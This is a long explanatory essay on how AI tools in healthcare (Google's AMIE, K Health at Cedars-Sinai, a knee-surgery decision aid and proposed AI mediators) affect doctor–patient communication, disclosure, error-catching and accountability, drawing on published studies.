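The researchers also asked participants to rank five possible disclosures. The most popular, which 33% of respondents ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This is untrue if Dr. T. sent the draft unchanged. It would be more accurate for the doctors in one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, who substantially changed the drafts but kept the pleasantries, so their patients may have been grateful for sympathy that the software wrote.

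### The argument over telling patients

Cavalier and colleagues argue that patient satisfaction should not determine whether clinicians disclose AI use. Patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where it came from, and hiding the source would add to the power that clinicians already have over them. Disclosure can also make it easier for patients to ask questions. A patient who knows that software drafted the advice can ask whether the doctor checked it against her heart condition without implying that the doctor was careless.

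The case for letting clinicians decide whether to disclose AI use is strongest when they have done most of the work on a reply. Doctors already reuse standard wording without telling patients where it came from. If a doctor has rewritten a draft and agrees with every sentence, the reply is the doctor's own, and an AI label might lead the patient to ignore good advice. Most of the doctors in Shared CAIRE chose not to mention the AI. But leaving the decision to clinicians works only if they can tell when they have checked a draft well enough, and the simulation gives little reason to think they can.

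The Duke results give little support to the worry that disclosure will needlessly upset patients. A more serious objection is that they won't read it. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology may overwhelm them. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people see a notice so often that they stop noticing it. If every message carries the same line, the woman with dizziness will soon skip it. If she is then injured, the clinic could still argue that she had been warned, so disclosure would have made her easier to blame without helping her catch the error.

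Cavalier and colleagues suggest letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI use, though they admit this would be difficult in practice. Disclosure could also depend on how much the clinician changed the draft. Researchers already measure this, so a clinic could label only the replies sent with few or no changes.

Doctors could avoid the label by altering a few words, and some edited replies would still contain errors. But patients would see the label less often and have more reason to pay attention to it. The woman with the weak heart would learn that her doctor had changed nothing in the advice about water, which would give her a good reason to write back and mention the cardiologist.

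## AMIE: AI interviews the patient before the doctor decides

Unlike software that drafts replies, an AI that interviews patients can ask for information they left out. It might have learned from the woman with dizziness that a cardiologist had told her to limit fluids. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental chatbot from Google, interviews patients by text.

Researchers have tried AMIE in two arrangements that give the doctor very different roles. In a simulation from July 2025, AMIE questioned the patient but gave no advice, and a doctor who never met the patient later approved a diagnosis and a plan. In a clinic study from March 2026, AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to real patients, who then saw a doctor as usual.

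### An interview without advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that a licensed professional must remain accountable for any individual diagnosis or treatment plan. It therefore separates interviewing the patient from giving medical advice. The doctor reviews the case at a convenient time after the conversation ends, which the paper calls "asynchronous oversight".

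AMIE begins with general questions about the patient's symptoms and medical history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to choose between them. It then shows the patient a summary, asks for corrections, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

A second AI agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, this agent makes up to three attempts to rewrite it. When one actor asked whether the symptoms could be something serious like cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities. The second agent looks only for advice and doesn't check whether AMIE has understood the patient.

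After the conversation, AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps. The doctor sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side and can edit the note and the message. The doctor then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested this with 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed each case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome.

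AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0% of consultations. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 91.7%, and the early-career doctors in 71.7%. The doctors' rate may be lower because they are used to telling patients what they think. A single rater judged each consultation, and it isn't always obvious what counts as advice. In one doubtful case, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

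The reviewing doctors sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. By contrast, all the doctors in Shared CAIRE refused to sign off a decision without seeing the patient. Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. But most doctors talk to their patients instead of typing, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be quite different.

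### What the doctors' edits achieved

Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the reviewing doctors edited AMIE's notes. The edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 cases (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43 (71.7%).

This is partly because AMIE left them little to improve. Its first choice of diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. When a list of diagnoses is already good, a random change is more likely to harm it than to help. Many edits also had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Doctors shortened AMIE's long notes, added urgent referrals, or reworded passages with billing in mind. They had no training in the task and, because the cases were invented, they couldn't plan around the tests and clinics of a particular hospital.

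But in 43.3% of cases, the independent physicians thought that the reviewing doctor had not edited the message appropriately. Raters can be wrong, and doctors often disagree about how cautious to be. Even so, such frequent disagreement between experienced doctors is a concern because the arrangement relies on a doctor's approval to make the advice safe.

The reviewing doctors seem to have been better at correcting facts. AMIE's notes contained invented or mistaken details at a rate of 12.5%, slightly below the rates for the human interviewers, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the doctors consistently corrected them. In the Baltimore and Washington simulation, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. AMIE's reviewers had the transcript next to the note and could check a detail in seconds, which may explain some of the difference. But Vedadi and colleagues' finding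 is less reliable because it comes from reading through the edits rather than planting a known number of errors.

Doctors often deleted AMIE's explanation of why it preferred one diagnosis to another. This makes the note easier to read, but a patient or a court would want to see those reasons if the diagnosis proved wrong.

### How a symptom disappears

In one simulated case, AMIE's note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical symptom of an inflamed gallbladder. AMIE then used the absence of this pain as evidence against that diagnosis.

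The patient's best chance to catch such an error is the summary at the end of the interview. If the summary mentions the pain but AMIE leaves it out of the note, the patient can't object, because the patient never sees the note. The second agent won't react either, because it checks for advice, not missing symptoms. The doctor could find the pain in the transcript but may read only the note, which is shorter and looks complete. The patient might still question the final message, but only after a doctor has approved it.

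The simulation gave the researchers an unusually good record, made up of the transcript, AMIE's original note, the doctor's edited version and the message, so they could establish where the mention of pain was lost. A clinic would have to keep all four to do the same. If it kept only the final note, nobody could tell whether AMIE had omitted the pain or the doctor had deleted it. The full record also exposes the doctor to blame, because it proves that the information was on the screen.

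An error is harder to catch when AMIE never asks the right question. If a patient with abdominal pain also has a fever and AMIE doesn't ask about it, the transcript will still look consistent. For each case, examiners had listed ten warning signs worth asking about, and AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. This was more than either group of human interviewers covered, and a good clinician would not normally ask about all ten.

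Doctors could not send the patient a quick question, for example about a fever. They could only approve the message or request another consultation, and some complained afterwards that this was too restrictive. With a third option, they might have approved fewer messages.

### Live supervision at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested the other arrangement at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both this study and the simulation.

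One hundred patients with a new complaint chatted with AMIE on a computer up to five days before an urgent appointment. At the end, AMIE told them which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, which next steps they might discuss with the doctor. The doctor was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit.

A supervising physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the conversation if someone was in immediate danger, if the AI was causing the patient serious distress, if continuing could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

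No supervisor stopped a chat. According to the March preprint, supervisors made remarks to three patients:

- One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have.
- One clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE's statement that an operation lay in the future, when the patient had already had it.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

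The absence of safety stops is encouraging, but it can't rule out uncommon dangers. If AMIE made a dangerous mistake in 1 in 100 chats, there would still be a 37% chance of no such mistakes in a study of this size. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Patients may also behave differently when they know a doctor is watching than when they are alone at home, where they might, for instance, argue with the chatbot about something they read online.

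Two of the original participants had to leave the study because they turned out to want help with a pregnancy-related and a mental health problem, not the problems the clinic had booked them in for. This is a small piece of evidence on whether patients will tell an AI things missing from their records, a question Shared CAIRE left open. It doesn't show that these two would have kept their problems from a doctor.

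Live supervision takes far too much of doctors' time for routine use. The clinic needed one doctor to watch the chat and another to see the patient, which took more of doctors' time than an ordinary appointment. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less demanding version at the telehealth company Alan, where a doctor must rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over. A doctor must still be available whenever patients want to chat.

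### The 90% figure

Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, or 90% (two of the hundred patients never had their appointment). This is a generous test, because AMIE's lists could be long. The final diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%.

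For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. Some of these clinicians had read AMIE's list before deciding, so the 90% figure partly measures their agreement with it. Accuracy was somewhat lower but still high among the 46 patients with test-confirmed diagnoses, which suggests that the problem is not severe.

The same difficulty affects much larger studies. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list, so the figure does not measure how often the AI was right.

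### Doctors who had not read the transcript

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of these surveys, they reported that they had not had a chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. So there is evidence for only 44 visits that the clinician had seen AMIE's output beforehand.

The reasons were practical. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, which took time. When the patient was seeing a resident (a doctor in training), staff sent the transcript to the resident but not to the supervising senior doctor, because nobody could predict who that would be. As a result, the senior doctor, who had the most authority over the decision, was the least likely to have read what the patient told the AI.

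Clinicians who could review AMIE's output found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Several said they spent less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking and discussing what they already had.

Reading the transcript can make some errors more likely and others less likely. If the operation whose date AMIE got wrong had removed the patient's gallbladder, the patient would know this and might object. Even if the patient said nothing and no supervisor was watching, the doctor could still ask about past operations, check the record or notice the scar. A doctor who started afresh would probably catch the mistake, but one who had skimmed a confidently worded summary might not ask.

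Suppose the patient tells AMIE about chest pain when climbing stairs. AMIE records it correctly, and the patient doesn't mention it again because they assume the doctor knows. If the doctor never opened the transcript, the AI interview has made the visit more dangerous than an ordinary one, where the patient would have had to tell the doctor everything.

An unopened warning in the record would look very bad for the doctor. Mock jurors were hard on radiologists who dismissed a correct warning from an AI, and they might be nearly as hard on a doctor who never opened one. To judge the case fairly, investigators would need to know when the transcript arrived and whether the doctor opened it. If it arrived an hour after the appointment, the clinic is at fault. A supervisor's spoken corrections also need to be recorded, because they won't appear in the chat transcript unless someone adds them.

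### Cedars-Sinai and K Health

Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, already uses an AI interview in routine care. Its virtual clinic runs on K Health software that relies on older kinds of machine learning and a set of medical rules, not on a large language model. A patient with a sore throat, for example, answers about 25 questions in five minutes. The software combines the answers with the patient's record and gives the doctor suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. It also gives the patient information about conditions with similar symptoms. The patient then has a video visit with a doctor.

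Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined 461 of these visits from the summer of 2024. Expert physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. These averages don't show how often one was good when the other was bad. The approximate numbers below combine the study's four ratings into two.

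| | Doctor's decision optimal or reasonable | Doctor's decision inadequate or potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's advice optimal or reasonable** | 327 visits | 70 visits |
| **AI's advice inadequate or potentially harmful** | 39 visits | 25 visits |

The doctors made a poor decision in about 95 visits, and the AI gave poor advice in about 64. Always picking the better of the two would have left only about 25 visits with a poor decision. Nobody can do that perfectly, but the gap shows how much a doctor and an AI could gain from checking each other.

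Doctors and the AI tended to make different mistakes. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, left out urine tests for patients with repeated infections, and sometimes overlooked a warning sign such as eye pain in someone who wears contact lenses. The AI sent healthy young people with COVID-19 to the emergency department unnecessarily, and it missed the significance of heart failure in a patient who was coughing at night. Doctors did better when they could see the problem on video, or when the patient's story changed between the chat and the visit, as when some patients contradicted what they had told the AI about being short of breath.

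The comparison probably favors the AI. The researchers chose symptoms for which the AI was already known to be accurate and left out the visits in which it had withheld its advice. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI, and they read transcripts without seeing the video, so they could not see what the doctor saw. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped conduct the ratings. Nobody followed up on the patients' outcomes.

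It is also unclear whether the doctors were overruling the AI. They had to scroll down to see its suggestions, and the researchers do not know how many did. Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author, called this the study's "major uncertainty" in a statement quoted by ConsultantLive. When a doctor left out a test the AI had recommended, the record shows a disagreement, but the doctor may never have seen the advice.

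In court, a patient's lawyer could accuse the doctor of ignoring a sensible recommendation, and the doctor could reply only by admitting to not having looked at it. Software can easily record whether a doctor has opened a recommendation, but that record could later be used against the doctor, as American physicians feared when Mansi and colleagues interviewed them.

### What the accountable doctor contributes

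Vedadi and colleagues write that the reviewing doctor "retains accountability of the clinical decision". A doctor can be accountable in this sense without improving the diagnosis. One who has read the transcript and agrees with AMIE can tell the patient why, and the patient then has someone to question and, if necessary, complain about.

This has some value, but it is not the same as safety. A patient who hears that a doctor reviews every case will assume that the review makes the diagnosis more accurate. In the simulation, the review worsened the diagnosis about three times as often as it improved it. A clinic that adopted the arrangement mainly because someone has to sign would be using its doctors as liability sinks.

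The best argument for the doctor's review is that average quality may be the wrong measure. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 cases, makes the list of diagnoses slightly worse in 200 of them, and stops two patients from staying at home with a heart attack. The review would lower the average rating, but most people would want the doctor to continue. A simulation with 60 cases is too small to detect a benefit this rare.

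The Cedars-Sinai figures offer only weak support for this defence. The AI's advice was potentially harmful in about 13 visits, and the doctors made a safer decision in only about four of them. In about 13 other visits, the doctor's decision was potentially harmful and the AI's advice was not. These estimates rest on very few cases, and the doctors may not have seen the advice, so we can learn little from them about how well doctors can catch an AI's dangerous errors when looking for them.

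The Cedars-Sinai doctors could get new information by looking at a sore eye or hearing a patient change their story. The reviewing doctors in the AMIE simulation had only the text that AMIE had already analysed, and doctors probably add least when they judge the same text again. The 40% saving in time may therefore come from removing the part of the consultation in which a doctor is most useful. If so, clinics would do better to have doctors speak briefly to the patient than edit long notes.

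In the Boston arrangement, the doctor still takes a history, examines the patient and makes a decision they can explain, so they can still be properly accountable for the visit even if they haven't read the transcript. But they can't explain what AMIE told the patient three days earlier. AMIE's list omitted the right diagnosis for 10 of the 98 patients. If a patient felt reassured after such an omission and ignored a new symptom before the appointment, the doctor would have had no part in the error.

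In the study, the supervisor was there to deal with this, but without one, nobody in the clinic checks the AI's advice before the patient acts on it. Madeira and colleagues propose holding each party accountable for the risks it controlled. The developer would then be accountable for a misleading list, and the clinic for deciding to show it to patients without review. A clinic that wanted the doctor to be accountable for the list would at least have to give the doctor the transcript on time and a few minutes to read it.

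Patients cannot fill the gap on their own, because they are poor judges of whether a list of seven diagnoses is missing one. They can, however, judge better than anyone whether AMIE has recorded their symptoms and operations correctly, and both versions of AMIE ask them to check a summary.

### Newer models and larger trials

Both AMIE studies used models that Google has since surpassed. The simulation ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Boston study began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients because the replies had become too slow.

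*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of AMIE, built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that talks to patients over video and can guide them through parts of a physical examination. Across 100 simulated cases, physicians rated it as good as or better than primary care doctors at taking a history, making a diagnosis, planning treatment and observing physical signs. The actors who played the patients preferred the doctors for building rapport.

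If these results hold for real patients, doctors will lose some of the advantage they had at Cedars-Sinai, because the AI will also see the sore eye. Doctors who review its decisions will then improve average accuracy even less, and clinics will have more reason to remove the doctor altogether, as Utah has let the company Doctronic do for some prescription renewals.

In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health that will compare conversational AI with standard practice. Google has since launched the trial but has not yet reported results. In Google Research's *SymptomAI* study, 13,917 participants each talked to one of five experimental AI agents. That design can show which agent conducts the best interview, but not what a doctor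 adds to the interview.

To find that out, researchers would have to vary the doctor's role. They could randomly assign some patients to a doctor who only reads the transcript and others to a doctor who also speaks to them for five minutes, then compare how many serious errors reach the patients in each group. The software would also need to record whether the doctor opened the transcript.

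## AI in a three-way conversation: decision aids and proposed mediators

In both AMIE arrangements, the patient and doctor dealt with the AI at different times. An orthopaedic clinic in Austin, Texas, has tested a simpler arrangement, in which the patient and surgeon receive the same AI report at the same time and then discuss it. The information-only design in Shared CAIRE was similar, except that the patient saw the figures only if the doctor chose to turn the screen round.

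### The knee trials

The patients in Austin had advanced osteoarthritis of the knee and had to decide whether to have the joint replaced. The alternatives include exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections. About one in five people who have the operation do not improve meaningfully, so the decision depends on the patient's chance of improving, as well as how much pain they can live with and how long they can stay off work.

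Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested a tool named Joint Insights. It begins with educational material about the condition and its treatments. The patient then rates how much pain relief they want, how ready they are for recovery and how much surgical risk they would accept. Finally, a machine-learning model estimates their chances of improvement and of complications after surgery, and the software reports these alongside the patient's preferences.

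The researchers randomly assigned patients to the full tool or to the educational material alone, and analysed results for 129 patients. Surgeons went through the report with the full-tool group during the appointment. Afterwards, patients answered questions about whether the surgeon had offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons of each option and asked what they wanted. The average "decision quality" score from these answers was 68.9 out of 100 with the full tool and 48.8 without it. Consultations took about two minutes longer with the report, but this difference could be due to chance.

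Such experiments are rare; Giorgetti and colleagues found only six on AI and shared decision-making, compared with 30 conceptual papers. The clinic that ran the first trial then ran a larger one with 201 patients, reported in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025). Decision quality was again higher with the full tool (84.4 against 71.4). Patients in that group were also more likely to receive the treatment they had wanted (91% against 76%), and they regretted their decisions less six to nine months later. However, patients' ratings of how hard the surgeon had tried to involve them did not clearly differ between the groups, although they had in the first trial.

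The difference in knee scores is hard to believe. After six to nine months, the average was 69.5 out of 100 in the group with the full tool and 47.0 in the other group. Surgery can't explain much of it, because only about ten more patients in every hundred had the operation in the full-tool group. Even if each of those extra operations had raised a patient's score by 50 points, the group's average would have risen by only 5. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who used the tool were more engaged and kept to their treatment plans. That may be so, but another clinic should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

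It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. The control group received neither the predictions nor the questions about preferences, and a surgeon who reads that a patient dreads a long recovery will probably discuss it even without an algorithm. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing AI tools with a good decision aid that has no AI, which neither trial did. The surgeons also knew which patients had the report, and one of the two surgeons in the later trial had helped develop the tool.

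Patients supply the information about their own pain and mobility, so they can correct some of what goes into the report. Neither they nor the surgeon can easily check the model. Its developers trained it on data from more than 700,000 people who had the operation, but have not published a peer-reviewed account of how they built and validated it. In a validation test, when one patient had improved and another had not, the model gave the patient who improved the higher chance of benefit about 77% of the time.

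The model predicts the results of surgery but not of exercise or weight loss, so patients see a personal prediction for surgery and only general information about the other options. This might make surgery more attractive. Across the two trials, 41 of 170 patients with the full tool had the operation, compared with 22 of 160 without it. Neither trial was large enough to establish a difference on its own, and some of the extra operations may have been good decisions that patients without the tool missed.

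The surgeon remains responsible for offering the operation. If it goes badly, the report shows what the surgeon told the patient and how much risk the patient was willing to accept. That record protects a surgeon who explained the figures properly, but it would also help one who didn't.

### AI as a member of the team

In Austin, the AI's role ends once it has produced the report. *Reimagining Healthcare Teams* (James, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a larger role for the AI, as a member of the diagnostic team along with the patient and the clinician. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, funded and published this brief, but the brief isn't the agency's official position.

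The example in the AHRQ brief is Ms. Hopkins, a 72-year-old whose smartwatch has warned her three times in a month about an abnormal heart rhythm. She felt well and didn't trust the watch, so she told nobody until her yearly check-up. A heart tracing at the visit is normal, but her sister has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and Ms. Hopkins wonders whether she needs more tests.

The watch, Ms. Hopkins and the clinician each have information the others lack. The watch was recording when the abnormal rhythm supposedly occurred, whereas the clinic's tracing covers only a short period when the rhythm may have been absent. Ms. Hopkins knows how she felt and what she was doing at the time, and the clinician should know how often such watches give false alarms. Information from any of the three could help correct a mistake by another, as long as Ms. Hopkins mentions the warnings.

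The AHRQ brief divides the duties unevenly. The clinician must review the tool's safety and reliability, make sure everyone's role is clear, align the team's goals with the patient's values and regularly evaluate how the team is working. The patient wears the device as recommended and reports changes, and the AI runs as expected and sends alerts. The brief's table of roles lists the clinician's recommendation of an algorithm as the AI's contribution to setting shared goals.

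Calling the AI a team member changes little about accountability. A human colleague who misreads a heart tracing can explain what happened and may face a disciplinary hearing. If the watch is wrong, Ms. Hopkins will ask the clinician for an explanation, although the clinician neither designed it nor, in this case, recommended it. James and colleagues want clinicians to tell developers and hospital managers how well a tool performs, but this adds to the clinician's duties.

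### A mediator between patient, parent and doctor

*Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) proposes an AI whose main job is to help people understand one another. Its hypothetical patient, Alex, is a 16-year-old with chronic kidney disease whose doctor tells him to eat much less salt. Alex and his parent agree to the plan, but he shares snacks with friends at school and plays this down at home. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but they don't fit the family's budget or tastes. By the next appointment, Alex has not kept to the diet consistently.

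With a mediator, Alex would log his meals before the appointment, and the AI would look for patterns, such as salty food after team practice. It would ask him when the diet was hardest to follow and prepare a summary for everyone. During the visit, it could show how his blood pressure might change if he followed the diet strictly or only most of the time. The doctor might then realise that the strict plan was unrealistic, and Alex might realise that feeling well doesn't mean his kidneys are safe.

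All three people could correct the AI, because Alex knows what he ate, his parent knows what they cooked, and the doctor has the blood pressure readings. The doctor keeps the authority to decide, and Alex keeps a say in his own care. Chung and colleagues ask how responsibility should be divided if the AI gets something wrong, but they do not answer.

A companion study points to a problem with showing everyone the same summary. In *Co-designing for the Triad*, Chung, Snyder and colleagues (2026) held separate workshops for six young kidney patients, six caregivers and seven health professionals. One patient wanted time alone with the medical team so as not to feel "like someone else is watching". A caregiver admitted that they had always spoken for their child.

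If Alex expects his parent to read the log, he may leave out the crisps. The doctor would then see high blood pressure in a boy who apparently eats very little salt, and might prescribe more medication. A private log could prevent this, but the AI would then have information that the parent doesn't, and someone would have to decide whether the AI should pass it on to the doctor.

Nobody has yet tested such a mediator with real families. The closest evidence is *Understanding Perspectives of Patients, Caregivers and Clinicians towards Emerging Collaborative-decision Making Technologies*, in which Chung, Ortega and colleagues (2026) described an AI voice assistant for appointments to 19 people, apparently the same participants. Caregivers were the most open to the technologies. One patient worried that the AI might confuse their disease with another, and one clinician disliked AI tools because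 they invent things.

### When the AI assumes the wrong goal

Alex, his parent and his doctor want different things, and a ranking of treatments has to favour one goal over another. Suppose a 79-year-old woman with cancer lives alone and above all wants to stay independent. An AI compares two treatments and puts the intensive one first because patients live longer on it. These are invented figures for someone like her:

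| | Average survival | Months living independently | Months needing daily help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment | 30 months | 12 | 18 |
| Gentler treatment | 24 months | 20 | 4 |

Let *w* be the value she places on a month of needing daily help, compared with 1 for an independent month. The intensive treatment is then worth 12 + 18*w*, and the gentler one 20 + 4*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.57. By ranking the treatments on survival alone, the AI has in effect set *w* at 1. If she would set it at 0.3, the gentler treatment is better for her, by 21.2 to 17.4.

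The AI has made no factual mistake here. *Owning Decisions*, a 2024 paper on responsibility for decisions made with AI, distinguishes disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. It points out that a system can get every fact right and still evaluate those facts differently from its user.

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) argues that this threatens shared decision-making. If developers build fixed value judgements that nobody can see into an AI, medicine may drift back towards paternalism, where someone else decides what is good for the patient. The woman's doctor might present the intensive treatment as what the evidence recommends, and neither would notice that the recommendation relied on values built into the software, when only she could decide what mattered to her. McDougall therefore wants "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's goals and help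 the clinician discuss them.

McDougall's example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020, *Ethics of medical AI*). In an early study in India, the lung cancer treatment local experts chose was in the green or amber group 96.4% of the time. We can't infer from this agreement what patients wanted, because the experts and the software may both have put survival first.

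Di Nucci and colleagues reply to fears about such systems by distinguishing advice from decisions. Watson gave advice, which the oncologist and patient were free to reject. It also displayed information about side effects, so an attentive oncologist could raise the issue. But people reject advice only when they see a reason to, and a green label gives no information about independence. McDougall did not oppose these systems, and replied to a critic in *No we shouldn’t be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that they bring opportunities as well as risks.

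An AI for the woman with cancer could show her the whole table, ask how she feels about needing daily help, and rank the treatments again. It would have to ask carefully, because people can't always express their values as ratings on a scale. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, also from 2024, describes a patient, Alice, who prefers a longer life to comfort, but only if chemotherapy lets her live to see her granddaughter. If the baby is due in seven months, Alice needs to know her chance of being alive then, which could be lower with a treatment that has a longer average survival.

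Some developers would rather infer patients' preferences from medical records and other data than ask about them. Di Palma and colleagues accept such inferences as a way to find questions to ask, but not as a substitute for the answers of a patient who can speak. They also want people to be able to challenge the AI's objective, because a system told to take an insurer's point of view may favour different outcomes even when the clinical facts are the same.

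Value-flexible AI would move some responsibility to the patient. If the woman sets *w* at 0.3 and later regrets the gentler treatment, the developer can argue that the ranking followed her instructions. That argument is reasonable if someone explained what the setting meant, but much less so if she moved a slider in a waiting room without that explanation.

### When both people trust the same wrong number

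As in the insulin example, discussion can correct the AI's mistake about a fact that the patient or the doctor knows, but not a mistake caused by a hidden flaw in its training data. In the second case, discussion can even lead the patient and doctor to a worse treatment.

Suppose the figures for the gentler treatment came from fitter patients, and someone like her would live independently for only 10 of the 24 months. The gentler treatment is then worth 10 + 14*w*, which is less than 12 + 18*w* for any *w* from 0 to 1. She and her doctor discuss her values well but still choose the worse treatment. If they had followed the AI's original ranking, they would have chosen the better one.

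The knee trials could not have detected a mistake like this. A surgeon and patient who spent 20 minutes discussing a wrong prediction would still score high on decision quality, because the questions were about how they made the decision. The patient might also feel less uncertain after seeing a precise number that the surgeon seemed to believe.

A second person helps most when they check independently. Suppose a doctor misses two-thirds of an AI's errors, as in the simulation near Baltimore and Washington, and a patient would miss the same proportion. If they checked separately, both would miss about 44% of the errors (⅔ × ⅔). If the patient trusted whatever the doctor trusted, both would still miss 67%. A patient who watches a doctor accept a prediction without question will probably accept it too.

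Asking the AI to check its own work is not a good substitute. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten large language models in which asking "Are you sure?" made their diagnoses less accurate overall, because the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

As a simple precaution, the doctor can make a rough estimate and ask about the patient's daily life before either of them looks at the AI's figures. If the woman has said that she needs help with shopping, a prediction of 20 months of independent living may look odd. The doctor would be more certain that the prediction doesn't fit her if the software also showed that it was trained on data from fitter patients.

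### Responsibility beyond the consultation

Some errors are invisible in any single consultation. If an AI gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of improvement and only 60 improve, each of the other 40 may seem to have been unlucky. The error becomes visible only when someone counts the outcomes across all 100. Di Palma and colleagues note that a score of 0.82 doesn't necessarily mean an 82% chance, and that a probability is meaningful only if predicted risks match what happens to patients.

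This is a good reason to place responsibility in the organisation as well as the consulting room, as their framework does. It applies to any AI that influences a shared decision and has five requirements:

- Tell the patient how the AI affected the recommendation.
- Check the output against independent evidence, and let people challenge it.
- Ask the patient directly what matters to them.
- Agree what to do about anything uncertain, who will do it and when to review the decision.
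- Make clear who is responsible for the tool and for follow-up, in the consultation and in the organisation.

The clinician has to verify important outputs, explain how they affected the advice and record the reasoning. The organisation has to choose and configure the tool, monitor its performance, track versions, train staff and give them a way to report problems. Di Palma and colleagues consider human oversight superficial if the clinician lacks the time, information or authority to challenge the AI.

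After an injury, they would reconstruct what happened before deciding who was responsible. The hospital should answer for the error if it bought the cancer software without checking whether it worked for frail patients, but the woman's doctor should if the hospital had warned its doctors and hers forgot. This is fairer than starting with whoever signed the notes, but it describes who ought to be accountable, and a court would still apply ordinary negligence and product liability law.

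The framework is also untested. Di Palma and colleagues derived it from 21 sources, and one author did all the coding. They don't yet know whether it improves decisions or how much paperwork it would create. Busy clinicians could easily treat the five requirements as a box-ticking exercise, and Di Palma and colleagues caution that documentation alone doesn't prove that a patient took part.

Even a conscientious hospital may struggle to check an AI's predictions. In the later knee trial, only 25 patients who received the AI's report had surgery, far too few to show whether outcomes given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. Hospitals would have to pool their results, or the developer would have to collect them from every clinic that uses the tool and publish what it finds.

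## Patients who bring a chatbot's advice to the doctor

A hospital can test, configure or stop using an AI tool that it buys, but it has no such control over a chatbot that a patient consults at home. The doctor may first learn of the chatbot when the patient shows them its advice during an appointment.

According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. In a survey by West Health (2026) and Gallup, more than half of recent users said they researched questions before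 or after a doctor's appointment.

### What the makers offer and disclaim

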